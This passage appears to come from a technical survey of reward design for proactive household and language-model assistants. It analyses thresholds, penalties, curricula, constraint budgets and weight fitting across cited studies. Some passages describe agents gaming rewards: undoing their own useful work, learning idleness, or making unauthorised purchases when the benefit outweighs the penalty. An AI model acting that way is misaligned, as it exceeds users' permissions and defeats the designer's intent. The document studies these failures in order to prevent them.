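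These thresholds compare acting now with never acting, but a helper can also wait for more evidence. When the helper is 50% sure, switching on the machine at once is worth 0.23, or about 0.65 if it can still switch on the kettle after finding out that it guessed wrong. If it waits to see whether the user reaches for the tin, it will be 90% sure of one drink or the other, and switching on the right appliance will be worth 0.83. So the helper should wait, even though 50% is well above its threshold of 35%. *Proactive Service Agents* allows for this by including the value of the helper's later options in the value of silence. Waiting loses nothing here because the user turns to the machine last, but it would be a mistake if the user were about to press the switch.

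### Estimating need and acceptance separately

A single probability of "being right" hides a distinction. The user may need help but reject this particular offer, or accept an offer they had no need for. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, estimate the two separately, for an agent that watches people coding, writing and going about daily life. Let $p_{\text{need}}$ be the probability that the user needs help and $p_{\text{accept}}$ the probability that they would accept the offer. A false alarm costs $C_{FA}$ and missed help costs $C_{FN}$. Speaking has an expected cost of $(1-p_{\text{accept}})C_{FA}$, and silence has an expected cost of $p_{\text{accept}}\,p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}$. The agent should therefore speak when

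$$p_{\text{accept}}\ge\frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA}+p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}.$$

This is the earlier threshold with $B=0$ and $M$ scaled by the probability of need. If the two costs are equal, the agent must be 53% sure of acceptance when need is 90% likely, and 83% sure when need is only 20% likely. When the agent's first estimate falls within 0.1 of the threshold, it runs a slower, more careful analysis, which happened in about 11% of cases.

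Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 1,800 examples filtered from the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on 233 event sequences from the ProactiveBench benchmark. Recall is the share of real needs that the agent acted on, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its offers that were unwanted. F1 combines recall with the share of offers that were wanted.

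| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Proactive, an earlier specialised model | 100% | 50.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-8B before PRISM training | 73.8% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 98.1% | 27.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 98.9% | 22.9% | 86.6% |

Fu and colleagues emphasise the fall in false alarms from 50% to 23%, but the untrained Qwen3-8B already had a rate of 27%. PRISM mainly improved recall, raising it by 25 points without the usual increase in false alarms. Human experts also preferred PRISM to the teacher, though they judged 25.9% of its offers to be false alarms.

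Estimating need and acceptance separately mattered. When the agent assumed that help was always needed and considered only acceptance, 62.5% of its offers were false alarms, which Fu and colleagues attributed to users accepting help that comes at a bad moment. When it considered only need, 29.1% were false alarms. However, no users took part in the main test; three language models voted on whether help was needed and whether the user would accept it. An offer counted as correct only if both held, so an agent that ignored need was bound to do badly. The models' verdicts matched those of human volunteers on 89% of 229 events.

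Changing the relative weight of misses and false alarms had the effect the formula predicts. When a miss was weighted four times as heavily as a false alarm, the agent caught every need, and 29.6% of its offers were false alarms. When a false alarm was weighted 1.2 times as heavily as a miss, false alarms fell to 23.2% of offers, and the agent caught 89.6% of needs. The gate works outside the trained model, so a designer can adjust it for a particular user without retraining, whereas changing a penalty built into the reward requires retraining.

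The gate depends on good probabilities. With the untrained model's raw estimates, adjusting the threshold to need gave an F1 of 70.3%, worse than the 80.7% from a fixed threshold of 50%. *PRISM* is also inconsistent about which threshold it used. The derived threshold falls as need rises, but an appendix on one of the summary measures gives a default in the code that rises with need, and states that all reported results use that default. With equal costs and a 20% chance of need, the default would let the agent speak at a 17% chance of acceptance, whereas the derived rule requires 83%. The statement may apply only to that summary measure, but it weakens the results as evidence for the derived formula.

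### Charging more for more help

A threshold suits a helper that either acts or does not. In *shared control*, a person and a machine steer the same device together, and the question is how much of the steering the machine should do. BRACE, a system described by Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, sets a share $\gamma$ between 0 (the user has full control) and 1 (the machine does). Its reward at each step is

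$$\begin{aligned}R={}&-10\,[\text{collision}]+2.5\,\gamma\,p_{\max}[\text{near}]-1.5\,\gamma\,[\text{far}]\\&+3\,p_{\max}(d_{t-1}-d_t)-1.5\,\gamma^2+2\log p_{\text{true}}.\end{aligned}$$

Each square bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. "Near" and "far" refer to the distance from a target, and $d_{t-1}-d_t$ is the progress made in the step. $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability the system assigns to any target, and $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability it assigns to the real one.

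Because the penalty is squared, the best share of control rises gradually with the system's confidence. Near a target, and leaving progress and collisions aside, the reward for taking control is $2.5\,\gamma\,p_{\max}-1.5\,\gamma^2$, which is highest at $\gamma=0.83\,p_{\max}$. A system that is 90% sure should therefore take 75% of the control, and one that is 40% sure should take 33%. If the penalty were $1.5\,\gamma$ instead, the best choice would be no control below 60% confidence and full control above it. Far from any target, both penalties apply and the best share is zero.

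However, the formula's bonus for helping near a target has a weakness, because it depends on how confident the system is and applies even when the system has picked the wrong target. Only the last term penalises a wrong belief, so preventing the system from confidently steering someone to the wrong place depends on training its predictions.

Farhadi and colleagues removed parts of the reward in turn and retrained the system. Without the squared penalty, it helped too much and its final performance fell, although removing the term for progress lowered performance more. They measured performance by cumulative reward, which is weak evidence of how people would have felt about the extra help. In a separate study, 12 people moved a cursor to targets past obstacles. They succeeded in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 86.8% when they set the machine's share of control themselves, and 72.1% unaided. On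 average, BRACE's share rose from 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 once the target was clear. A few participants still preferred to steer alone.

In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*, Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) deduct more reward for more intrusive help. Their robot caregiver talks a person with dementia through a shopping task, and they want it to give as little help as the person needs, so that the person stays engaged and independent. Completing a subtask earns 50 points, with nothing deducted if the robot stayed silent, 1 point if it encouraged the person, 3 if it gave a cue such as "Is there anything missing?", and 5 if it gave an instruction. Finishing a whole task earns 20 points, and skipping a subtask loses 10. Each attempt loses a total of 2 points, plus 5 if the person is angry and 1 each if they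 are forgetful, confused or disengaged.

In simulation, the trained robot earned about twice as much reward as one acting at random, but it did not learn to withhold help. When the person showed no sign of difficulty, the best policy still gave a cue, averaging 144.3 points, compared with 139.2 for a policy that gave an instruction at that point and 133.5 for one that gave encouragement. None of the policies Yuan and colleagues compared stayed silent.

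The weights and the simulator together explain this. An untroubled person has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful at the next attempt and a 30% chance of becoming confused, and a cue reduces both chances to zero. If the conditions arise independently, the cue raises the chance of a trouble-free attempt from 37% to 76%, and the 3-point deduction is small compared with the 50 points earned for success. The deduction also applies only to the attempt that completes the subtask, so the agent loses no more points for an instruction that fails than for saying nothing.

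The reward therefore penalises help according to how intrusive it is, regardless of whether the person needed it. A designer who wants the robot to stay silent when all is well could add a separate penalty for unneeded help. Yuan and colleagues chose the simulator's probabilities from qualitative observations, and no person with dementia has yet tested the robot, so nobody knows whether early cues would prevent so many lapses in practice.

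### Change compared with what?

A designer can also penalise unwanted changes directly by comparing the home with a reference state, or *baseline*. NOPA's planner uses the home's state at the start of the episode. Another option is the state the home would have been in at the same moment without the helper.

Penalising changes from the starting state can penalise useful ones. For example, the designer could replace the irrelevance penalty with a penalty of 0.5 for each object that is not where the baseline has it, cancelled if the difference later disappears. If the baseline is the starting state, a helper that brings the sugar the designer left off the list ends with −0.54, because sugar on the table counts as a change. If the baseline is instead the home as it would be without the helper, the penalty lasts only until the user would have fetched the sugar, and the helper ends with −0.04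 for its walking.

Penalising departures from the starting state also rewards the helper for undoing what the user does. When the user puts a cup on the table, the helper can raise its score by 0.46 by carrying the cup back to the cupboard. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated the same problem in work on side effects published from 2018 onwards. In one of their small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a diner. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state took the sushi off the belt, although its task did not involve food.

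Penalising an agent for differences from a world without it can lead the agent to undo its own good work. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to the end and broken it. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the agent. A household helper penalised in this way would have a reason to catch a falling cup and then drop it. To remedy this, Krakovna and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it whole, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

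The designer must also decide how to measure a difference. Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability* charges for situations that have become harder to reach. If $s'$ is the baseline state, $s$ the actual one, and $R(s;x)$ a score from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, the penalty is the average loss over all states $x$:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

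*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a set of other goals that the agent might have had, which can be random. It charges for any change in how well the agent could achieve them after taking action $a$ rather than waiting:

$$\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\text{wait})\big|.$$

Either measure would improve on the flat penalty for switching on the kettle, because a hot kettle cools and leaves almost every option open, whereas a burnt-out one prevents any later task that needs boiling water.

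But both formulas measure what the *agent* can still do, so a robot would incur almost no penalty for putting the milk on a shelf that only it can reach. For an assistant, the designer would need to calculate the options left to the user, and would again have to forecast what the user would have done alone to set the baseline without the helper.

### Limits that no benefit can outweigh

*Proactive Service Agents* brings most of these costs together in one formula for the reward at each step:

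$$r_t=B^{\text{task}}_t+\beta B^{\text{long}}_t-\lambda_I C^{\text{int}}_t-\lambda_Q C^{\text{ask}}_t-\lambda_E C^{\text{exec}}_t-\lambda_P C^{\text{priv}}_t.$$

The formula rewards progress on the task and long-term good that the user would endorse. It penalises interruptions, questions, mistakes that someone has to reverse, and loss of privacy. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ convert these terms to a common scale. The survey does not suggest values for the weights or use the formula to train a helper.

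The list deliberately omits unauthorised actions. The survey argues that authorisation can't be enforced with a penalty, because a large enough benefit will outweigh it. Suppose the coffee helper loses 10 points for buying something without permission. It won't buy milk without permission to earn 1 point. But if a dinner has 12 sub-goals, worth 1 point each, that all depend on one purchase, buying without permission earns 12 − 10 = 2 points. Raising the penalty to 100 only means that the task has to be larger before this happens.

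Uncertainty makes the problem worse. If the helper is 95% sure the user would approve of buying the milk, the expected penalty is only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, less than the 1 point it gains. It would therefore buy the milk on a guess about permission, even though it could have checked.

The survey therefore removes forbidden actions before the helper compares rewards. The system keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified decision by the user can change it. The user's acceptance of earlier offers does not count. An action $a$ is available only if this record permits it and if

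$$\Pr[L(s,a)>H]\le\epsilon,$$

where $L$ is the possible severe loss, $H$ the largest loss the designer will tolerate, and $\epsilon$ a small probability. Staying silent is always permitted, and the helper may still be able to ask for authorisation.

The permission condition is more reliable because a program can look up whether the user has given permission, whereas it has to estimate the probability of a severe loss, and an overconfident helper will underestimate it. But a hard limit can also prevent useful actions. A helper with no permission to touch the stove must leave it on when the user goes out, however likely a fire may be, unless the designer or user planned for emergencies. The survey suggests separate levels of permission for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making irreversible commitments, so that a user can allow harmless actions without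 allowing everything.

A designer who wants to limit interruptions without banning them may not know how large a penalty to set. The survey suggests setting a budget instead, such as an average of five interruptions a day. Training can then raise the penalty until the helper stays within the budget. Because the budget applies to an average, it still allows fifteen interruptions one day followed by two days with none.

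The formula also gives no credit for acceptance. *Proactive Service Agents* treats acceptance as evidence to interpret, because a helper can raise its acceptance rate by choosing easy moments or by making refusal awkward. A helper that offers milk to someone already standing at the fridge may have its offer accepted almost every time. One that warns people about a kettle they have forgotten will sometimes be wrong, so if acceptance were rewarded, it would earn less per offer even though its help matters more.

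Acceptance data are also one-sided, since they record how the user responds to an offer but not whether the user needed help when the agent stayed silent. Fu and colleagues correct for this in PRISM by giving more weight in training to responses from situations where the agent seldom spoke. This correction can't recover anything about situations where the agent never spoke.

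## Setting the weights and the order of training

A designer has to choose a weight for the sub-goal credit and for each penalty, and decide when in training each one should apply. *Smart Help* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a full set of weights for a household robot and the effect of applying the penalty for unneeded help too early. It is an early design, with hand-set weights and GPT-3.5 as the language model for comparison. Later systems such as PRISM let a designer adjust such weights without retraining.

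### A user with one limitation

The helper works in 30 simulated kitchens, 20 for training and 10 for testing, from AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of home interiors. The user is a second program whose task is to make breakfast, make coffee or put food away. A planner splits each task into sub-goals. The sub-goals for making coffee are to get a mug, put it in the machine, switch the machine on and switch it off.

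Six numbers describe what the user can do: how high they can reach, how much they can lift, and whether they can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. Each user has either full ability or one limitation. Someone who can't switch things on will put the mug in the machine and then get stuck. The helper can't see the numbers or the sub-goals, so it has to infer both from what the user tries and fails to do.

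The helper has two parts. The first predicts the user's current sub-goal and abilities from five recent observations. Cao and colleagues trained it on 60,024 short labelled recordings and report 83.6% accuracy, although in about 35% of the recordings the user was out of sight and the correct sub-goal label was "none". They then froze the first part and trained the second with reinforcement learning to choose among 373 actions, such as picking up the bread or waiting.

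| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The helper completes one of the user's sub-goals | +20 |
| The user could have completed that sub-goal alone | −30 |
| Each ordinary step | −0.12 |
| Each impossible action, such as opening an apple | −0.5 |
| The task is unfinished at the end | −20 |

Cao and colleagues call the −30 an emotional term, because people may feel less capable when a robot takes over. They multiply it by a weight $\lambda_e$, for which they tried only 0 (off) and 1 (on).

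### What the numbers imply

Unneeded help earns 20 and loses 30, a net of −10. If $q$ is the probability that the user could manage alone, completing the sub-goal has an expected reward of

$$20-30\,\lambda_e\,q.$$

With $\lambda_e=1$ and the other terms ignored, this is positive when $q$ is below two thirds, which is again the intervention threshold for a benefit of 20 and a loss of 10. If $\lambda_e$ were less than two thirds, helping would earn a positive reward even when the helper was certain that the user didn't need it.

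The −20 for an unfinished task makes the helper bolder. Suppose the user's task will fail without this help if they can't manage alone, and will succeed with it. Staying idle then has an expected reward of $-20(1-q)$, and helping is better when

$$20-30q>-20(1-q),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q<0.8.$$

So if the choice is between helping now and never helping, the helper should step in even when it is 75% sure that the user could manage alone. Someone relearning a movement after a stroke would probably want it to wait much longer before helping.

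Because the step penalty is small, waiting ten steps to see whether the user succeeds loses only 1.2 points, whereas helping someone who could have managed alone loses 10. Once a user has tried to open the microwave and failed, the helper has good evidence that they need help. A well-trained helper should therefore usually let the user try first, unless the episode, which lasts at most 30 steps, is about to end.

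### Why an early penalty teaches idleness

Cao and colleagues trained four versions of the helper that differed in whether and when the −30 penalty applied. An epoch is one round of training. The *helping rate* is how often the helper helped when the user needed help, and *helping necessity* is meant to measure how much of the help was needed.

| Training | Task success | Helping rate | Helping necessity |
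|---|---|---|---|
| 840 epochs without the −30 | 0.419 | 0.412 | 0.408 |
| 840 epochs with the −30 | 0.181 | 0.200 | 0.193 |
| 840 epochs without it, then 240 more without it | 0.488 | 0.496 | 0.455 |
| 840 epochs without it, then 240 with it | 0.483 | 0.506 | 0.498 |

Applying the penalty from the start cut both task success and the helping rate by more than half. The same happened to a simpler helper with no separate part for inferring goals and abilities. Its success fell from 0.267 to 0.067, slightly below the 0.074 of a helper acting at random.

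An untrained helper completes sub-goals only by accident, and the user could have done most of them. When the user can't switch on the coffee machine, only one of the four sub-goals needs help. If the helper completes one of the four at random, its average reward is (20 − 10 − 10 − 10)/4 = −2.5. At breakfast, which can have seven sub-goals, the average is −5.7 if only one needs help. The average reward for completing a random sub-goal is positive only when more than a third of them need help. Because an untrained helper can't tell which ones do, it learns to avoid completing sub-goals before it can learn which ones to complete.

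Waiting also easily improves on random behaviour. By these weights, a helper that waits through a failed 30-step episode scores −23.6, while Cao and colleagues' random helper averaged −31.3. The incentive to wait exists without the −30 too, but then every sub-goal completed by accident earns 20, which reinforces further attempts.

A warm-up without the penalty avoids this problem. The helper first learns how to open a microwave and carry a mug. The penalty is then added, and it only has to change when the helper does these things.

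The benefit of then switching on the penalty is much less certain. Helping necessity rose by 0.090 between the end of the warm-up and the finished model, but it also rose by 0.047 in the version that continued training without the penalty. That leaves a gain of 0.043 from the penalty itself, and task success was 0.005 lower with it. Each version was tested on 420 episodes (ten rooms, 14 combinations of task and ability, three repeats), so two equally good helpers could differ by about 0.03 by chance. The published results have no error bars. Cao and colleagues also ran the second phase at a hundredth of the original learning rate, so the penalty had little chance to change the helper's behaviour.

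### Other ways to avoid idleness

The same problem arises in training walking robots. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewarded a four-legged robot for moving at a commanded speed and penalised it for how it moved. The robot could learn to ignore the command and stand still, which avoided several penalties. The remedy was to multiply the penalties by a factor that rose slowly from 0 to 1 during training. If a designer did this with Smart Help's −30 penalty, unneeded help would still earn a net positive reward until the factor passed two thirds.

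Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, switch the penalties on all at once, and the training program sets the timing automatically. Their learner has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. Once the critic has rated the actor's actions highly for a set number of steps, the program switches to the full reward. It stores both versions of the reward with every experience so that the second stage can reuse experience from the first.

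In Freitag and colleagues' simulated control tasks, the easier first stage helped more when the penalties were heavier, especially when they interfered with the task. The benefit came mainly from the trained network, and discarding the stored experience when switching stages made little difference. For a mobile robot, the researchers left out a collision penalty because it mainly discouraged exploration and did not improve final behaviour.

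*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024) uses a third schedule, which makes the weight of the secondary reward at each step proportional to the main reward at that step. This schedule would not protect the Smart Help robot, because the −30 arrives at the same step where the robot earns its full 20. The designer would have to tie the weight to the helper's recent success rate instead.

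*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that abruptly changing the reward during training can leave the critic predicting the wrong quantity, or the policy optimised for the intermediate objective. It recommends testing against the final objective throughout. For a helper, this means counting unneeded help during the warm-up, before it is penalised.

Another approach is to add a small penalty for waiting, as *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) does when a robot waits far from its target. A proactive helper often should wait, so its designer would have to apply the penalty only when the user is stuck, in effect penalising the helper for missing a need.

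Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, use the opposite order: they apply penalties from the start and can remove them once the agent complies. They study software agents that must follow rules, such as checking a condition before acting. Their training method runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the scores differ only by the penalties, and an attempt that did nothing gets the best score. Li and Shi call this the "inaction trap". When they trained with a penalty and no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run.

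Li and Shi's remedy keeps the reward for a finished task, credits the permitted version of each forbidden action, and starts from a few demonstrations of good behaviour. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, it cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode and raised productive actions from about 4 to about 13. The agent finished only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalties, so the result is weak evidence about more capable agents. Li and Shi state that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which makes independent replication more valuable.

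Smart Help also rewarded completed sub-goals, yet its helper still became idle. Li and Shi's agent can avoid destructive commands and still finish its task, so it can escape the penalty and earn the main reward. In Smart Help, the same action can earn 20 or lose 30, so a helper that avoids the action to escape the penalty also gives up the reward. A designer who penalises unneeded help therefore needs a warm-up more than one who penalises broken rules.

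### A rule about ability in place of a feeling

Smart Help's emotional term deducts 30 from the reward whenever the simulated user's ability is sufficient for the sub-goal, without measuring any emotion. A user who can lift a heavy pan, but only with pain, would count as not needing help, and one who can't reach a shelf but wants to try would count as needing it. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a study with people.

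The test also left out the seven combinations of task and ability in which the user could finish alone. The user needed some help in all of the remaining 14, so Cao and colleagues never measured whether the helper could go a whole task without intervening.

Their measure of necessary help has a problem as well. For $N$ test episodes, the paper defines it as

$$HN=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{n_i^{\text{needed}}}{n_i}\,F_i,$$

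where $n_i$ is the number of sub-goals the helper completed in episode $i$, $n_i^{\text{needed}}$ is how many of those the user could not have completed, and $F_i$ is 1 if the task was finished and 0 otherwise. The fraction can't exceed 1, so helping necessity can't exceed the success rate. Yet it does in seven of the 13 rows of results, including the finished model's (0.498 against 0.483). For one helper that plans by searching ahead, necessity is 0.266 and success only 0.178.

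The supplement gives no other definition. The calculation may have left out $F_i$, but the paper doesn't say so. The supplement also describes necessity as "relatively low" for a helper that knows the user's true goal, although that helper's value of 0.610 is the highest reported.

In eight of the 13 rows, necessity is within 0.01 of the helping rate. Necessity seems to depend much more on whether the helper helped at all than on whether it chose the right moments. The 0.043 gain from the penalty is therefore weak evidence that the robot became more considerate.

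### Fitting the weights to people's ratings

Smart Help penalises unneeded help half as much as it rewards needed help. Designers can instead derive this ratio from users' ratings of the help they receive. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed this approach for voice-operated telephone services in *PARADISE*, and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had previously set such weights from user satisfaction.

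Their method scores each conversation as

$$\text{Performance}=\alpha\,\mathcal N(\kappa)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal N(c_i).$$

Task success $\kappa$ measures how often the service and the caller exchanged the right information, corrected for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each $c_i$ is a quantity to minimise, such as the number of utterances. $\mathcal N$ puts $\kappa$ and each $c_i$ on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Callers rate their satisfaction, and *linear regression* finds the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ that best predict the ratings.

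Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for 16 callers and two train-timetable services. Service A asks the caller to confirm each detail. Service B builds its guess into the next question and leaves the caller to object. A is better at getting the details right, with an average $\kappa$ of 0.83 against 0.66, but its callers go through 27 utterances of correction on average, compared with ten for B. The regression gives

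$$\text{Performance}=0.40\,\mathcal N(\kappa)-0.78\,\mathcal N(\text{repairs}),$$

where repairs are the utterances spent on correcting misunderstandings. This accounts for 92% of the variation in satisfaction and puts B ahead, by 0.44 to −0.44, though the difference could be due to chance ($p<0.07$).

In the original units, the formula is approximately

$$\text{satisfaction}=3.3+2.1\,\kappa-0.12\times\text{repairs}.$$

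For a caller who got all the right information after ten repairs, the predicted rating is 4.3 and the rating in the data is 4. Under these weights, going from chance agreement to full success offsets about 18 repairs.

A designer can set the weights of a helper's reward in the same way. People watch or take part in a range of episodes and rate each one, and the regression predicts the ratings from the numbers of correct sub-goals, irrelevant actions and unneeded completions. If one unneeded completion lowers the rating by half as much as a needed one raises it, the net reward for unneeded help should be minus half the credit for needed help. Smart Help assumes this ratio, with −10 for unneeded help and +20 for needed help.

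Weights fitted to one helper's behaviour may be wrong for another's. Fitting the invented data separately for each service shows how far apart they can be:

| Callers used for the fit | Effect of full success | Effect of one repair | Repairs that cancel full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both services | +2.12 | −0.12 | 18 |
| Service A only | +1.33 | −0.10 | 14 |
| Service B only | +0.91 | −0.19 | 5 |

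Among B's callers, those who got the wrong information also made many repairs (the correlation between success and repairs is −0.93). Regression can't separate the effects of two causes that nearly always occur together, so its estimate of how much each contributes is unreliable. Repairs may also feel different to callers of each service. With A, the caller often only has to say no, while with B they have to notice a wrong assumption and correct it in a full sentence.

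Training a policy on the fitted formula can make the problem worse. The regression dropped the total number of utterances because it had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of repairs, so the final formula doesn't penalise extra utterances. A service trained on it could ramble freely as long as the caller never had to correct it, even if callers hated that. No caller in the original data had that experience, so their ratings couldn't reveal the omission.

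Walker and colleagues warn against applying fitted weights to other services or tasks, and propose repeating the procedure across many of them to see which factors carry over. They presented two case studies the following year in *Evaluating spoken dialogue agents with PARADISE* (1998). For a helper in training, repeating the procedure means collecting new ratings and refitting the weights after each large change in its behaviour.

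### A budget instead of a price

A designer can set a limit on wrong actions instead of searching for the right penalties, as *Proactive Service Agents* suggests for interruptions. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that each set of penalty weights has its own best policy, so searching for good weights usually requires a lot of retraining. The search can also fail. In a navigation task in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the designers added a penalty for stepping in lava, which lay in the way of the goal. Most of the resulting policies either broke the rule against stepping in lava or navigated badly.

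*Constrained* reinforcement learning states the limit directly. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard form, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Each action has a reward $R$ and a separate cost $C$, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\Big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tC_t\Big]\le d.$$

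If $C$ is 1 for every wrong action and there is no discounting, the budget $d$ is the average number of wrong actions allowed per episode.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends *Lagrangian* methods, which find the weights automatically. The training program still deducts a penalty $\lambda$ for each wrong action, but after each round it compares the average number of wrong actions $\bar C$ with the budget and adjusts the penalty:

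$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\bar C-d)\big).$$

The penalty rises while the helper exceeds the budget and falls while it is under. The constant $\eta$ sets how fast.

Suppose the coffee helper switches on an appliance as soon as its confidence passes the intervention threshold, and the designer allows 0.2 wrong appliances per morning. With a penalty of 0.5, the helper guesses while coffee and tea are equally likely, so it is wrong on half of all mornings. If $\eta=0.5$, the penalty rises by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.15 per round, from 0.50 to 0.65, 0.80, 0.95 and 1.10. Once the penalty exceeds 0.96, a guess with a 50% chance of being right is no longer worthwhile, so the helper waits until the user reaches for a tin. It is then wrong on one morning in ten.

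That is under budget, so the penalty falls by 0.05 per round. After three rounds the penalty is back at 0.95 and the helper guesses again. The helper settles into a cycle of one round of guessing and three of waiting, which averages exactly 0.2 wrong appliances per morning. The method meets the budget but uses all of it, with the helper making weak guesses a quarter of the time because the budget allows them. A designer should therefore set the budget at the number of errors that the help is worth, which may be well below what the user would tolerate.

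An assistant can interrupt rarely on average and still interrupt too often on some days. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) points out that a cost penalty sets a trade-off between success and cost but doesn't directly control how often an agent exceeds its budget. The paper's method limits the *probability* of exceeding each budget and learns a separate penalty for each. A household version might require that no more than one day in twenty has over five interruptions. One variant of the method also penalises the size of the excess, because a penalty on frequency alone would treat a day with six interruptions the same as a day with sixty.

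A helper that never acts never exceeds its budget, so a budget alone doesn't prevent idleness. Starting $\lambda$ at zero gives the helper a brief warm-up, but an untrained helper makes so many mistakes that the penalty may climb before it has learned anything useful. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a related failure in a program that controls how long a language model reasons about a question. If the only penalty is for going over budget, the controller can stop the reasoning before the question is solved. The proposed reward therefore also deducts points when the answer is wrong and part of the budget is unused. A helper's designer could similarly increase the penalty for a missed need when the helper still had interruptions left that day.

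## Rewards for language-model assistants that ask and suggest

Under the basic reward, a question counts as an irrelevant action because it completes no sub-goal. If the coffee helper asks "Coffee or tea?", it loses 0.5, even though the answer would show which appliance to switch on. Language-model assistants affect their users mainly by writing to them, so their designers need a better way to score messages. The usual adaptation credits the assistant for success at the whole task instead of for each sub-goal, and penalises it for the user's effort in reading and answering instead of for irrelevant actions.

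Let $p$ be the helper's probability that the user wants coffee (at least 50%), and let $e$ be the user's effort in answering, in the same units as the reward. Switching on the coffee machine without asking is worth $1.5p-0.52$ on average. Asking first and then switching on the right appliance is worth $0.98-e$. The helper should therefore ask when

$$1.5\,(1-p)>e.$$

If the effort of answering a question is valued at 0.1, the helper should ask whenever it is less than 93% sure, but if that effort is valued at 0.5, it should ask only when it is less than 67% sure. A single penalty for all questions will therefore either suppress useful questions that are easy to answer or allow tiresome ones.

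### Pricing questions by the user's effort

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalise questions according to how hard they are to answer. Their method, PPP (for productivity, proactivity and personalisation), trains agents to work on software problems and to answer questions by searching a large collection of documents. A language model rewrites detailed prompts from existing benchmarks as vague ones, cutting the average software request from 194 words to 11. One research prompt gives the dates and ages at which a child went missing, then asks what colour shirt the child was wearing on the last occasion. The vague version keeps only the question about the shirt.

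The agent sees the vague prompt, while a simulated user, played by the language model GPT-5-Nano, keeps the detailed one. The simulated user also sorts each of the agent's questions by effort:

| Effort | What the simulated user has to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer from the detailed prompt | +0.05 for the session, if all questions are of this kind |
| Medium | Think about it, then reply that they don't know | −0.1 per question |
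| High | Do extra work, such as reading code or documentation | −0.5 per question |

Each simulated user also has one of 20 settings for how they like to interact. One wants a single question at a time, another answers only multiple-choice questions, and a third wants no questions at all. Sun and colleagues used 12 of these in training and kept eight for testing, including users who want questions in Italian or with a joke. The agent gains 0.05 for complying fully. Most violations lose 0.1 or 0.5 each, but questioning a user who wants no questions loses 1, and so does each question short of three for a user who wants at least three. The total reward is

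$$R=R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{effort}}+R_{\text{preference}}.$$

The effort classes depend on what the simulated user knows, so they are easy to check, but they miss part of the burden on the user. Twenty easy questions earn the same 0.05 as one, so the agent loses no reward by asking for every detail separately, unless the user's preference limits the number of questions. A model trained on which messages users accept could replace these fixed classes, but the designer would need data on acceptance.

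### What clipping removes

PPP trains with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which compares a group of attempts at the same task, as Li and Shi's method does. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, Sun and colleagues print the training signal, or *advantage*, as

$$A_i=\frac{\operatorname{clip}(R_i,0,1)-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Clipping replaces any reward above 1 with 1 and any reward below 0 with 0. The table shows some cases calculated from the printed formulas, assuming that a solved task earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and the agent follows the user's preference.

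| Attempt | Reward before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, easy questions only | 1.10 | 1 |
| Solved, one high-effort question | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Solved, three high-effort questions | −0.45 | 0 |
| Failed, easy questions only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Failed, one medium-effort question | −0.05 | 0 |
| Failed, five high-effort questions | −2.45 | 0 |

The two bonuses raise the score only when the agent fails, solves part of the task, or loses points elsewhere. A failed attempt scores the same whether the agent asked five exhausting questions or a single unanswerable one, so an agent that is likely to fail has little reason to stop bothering the user.

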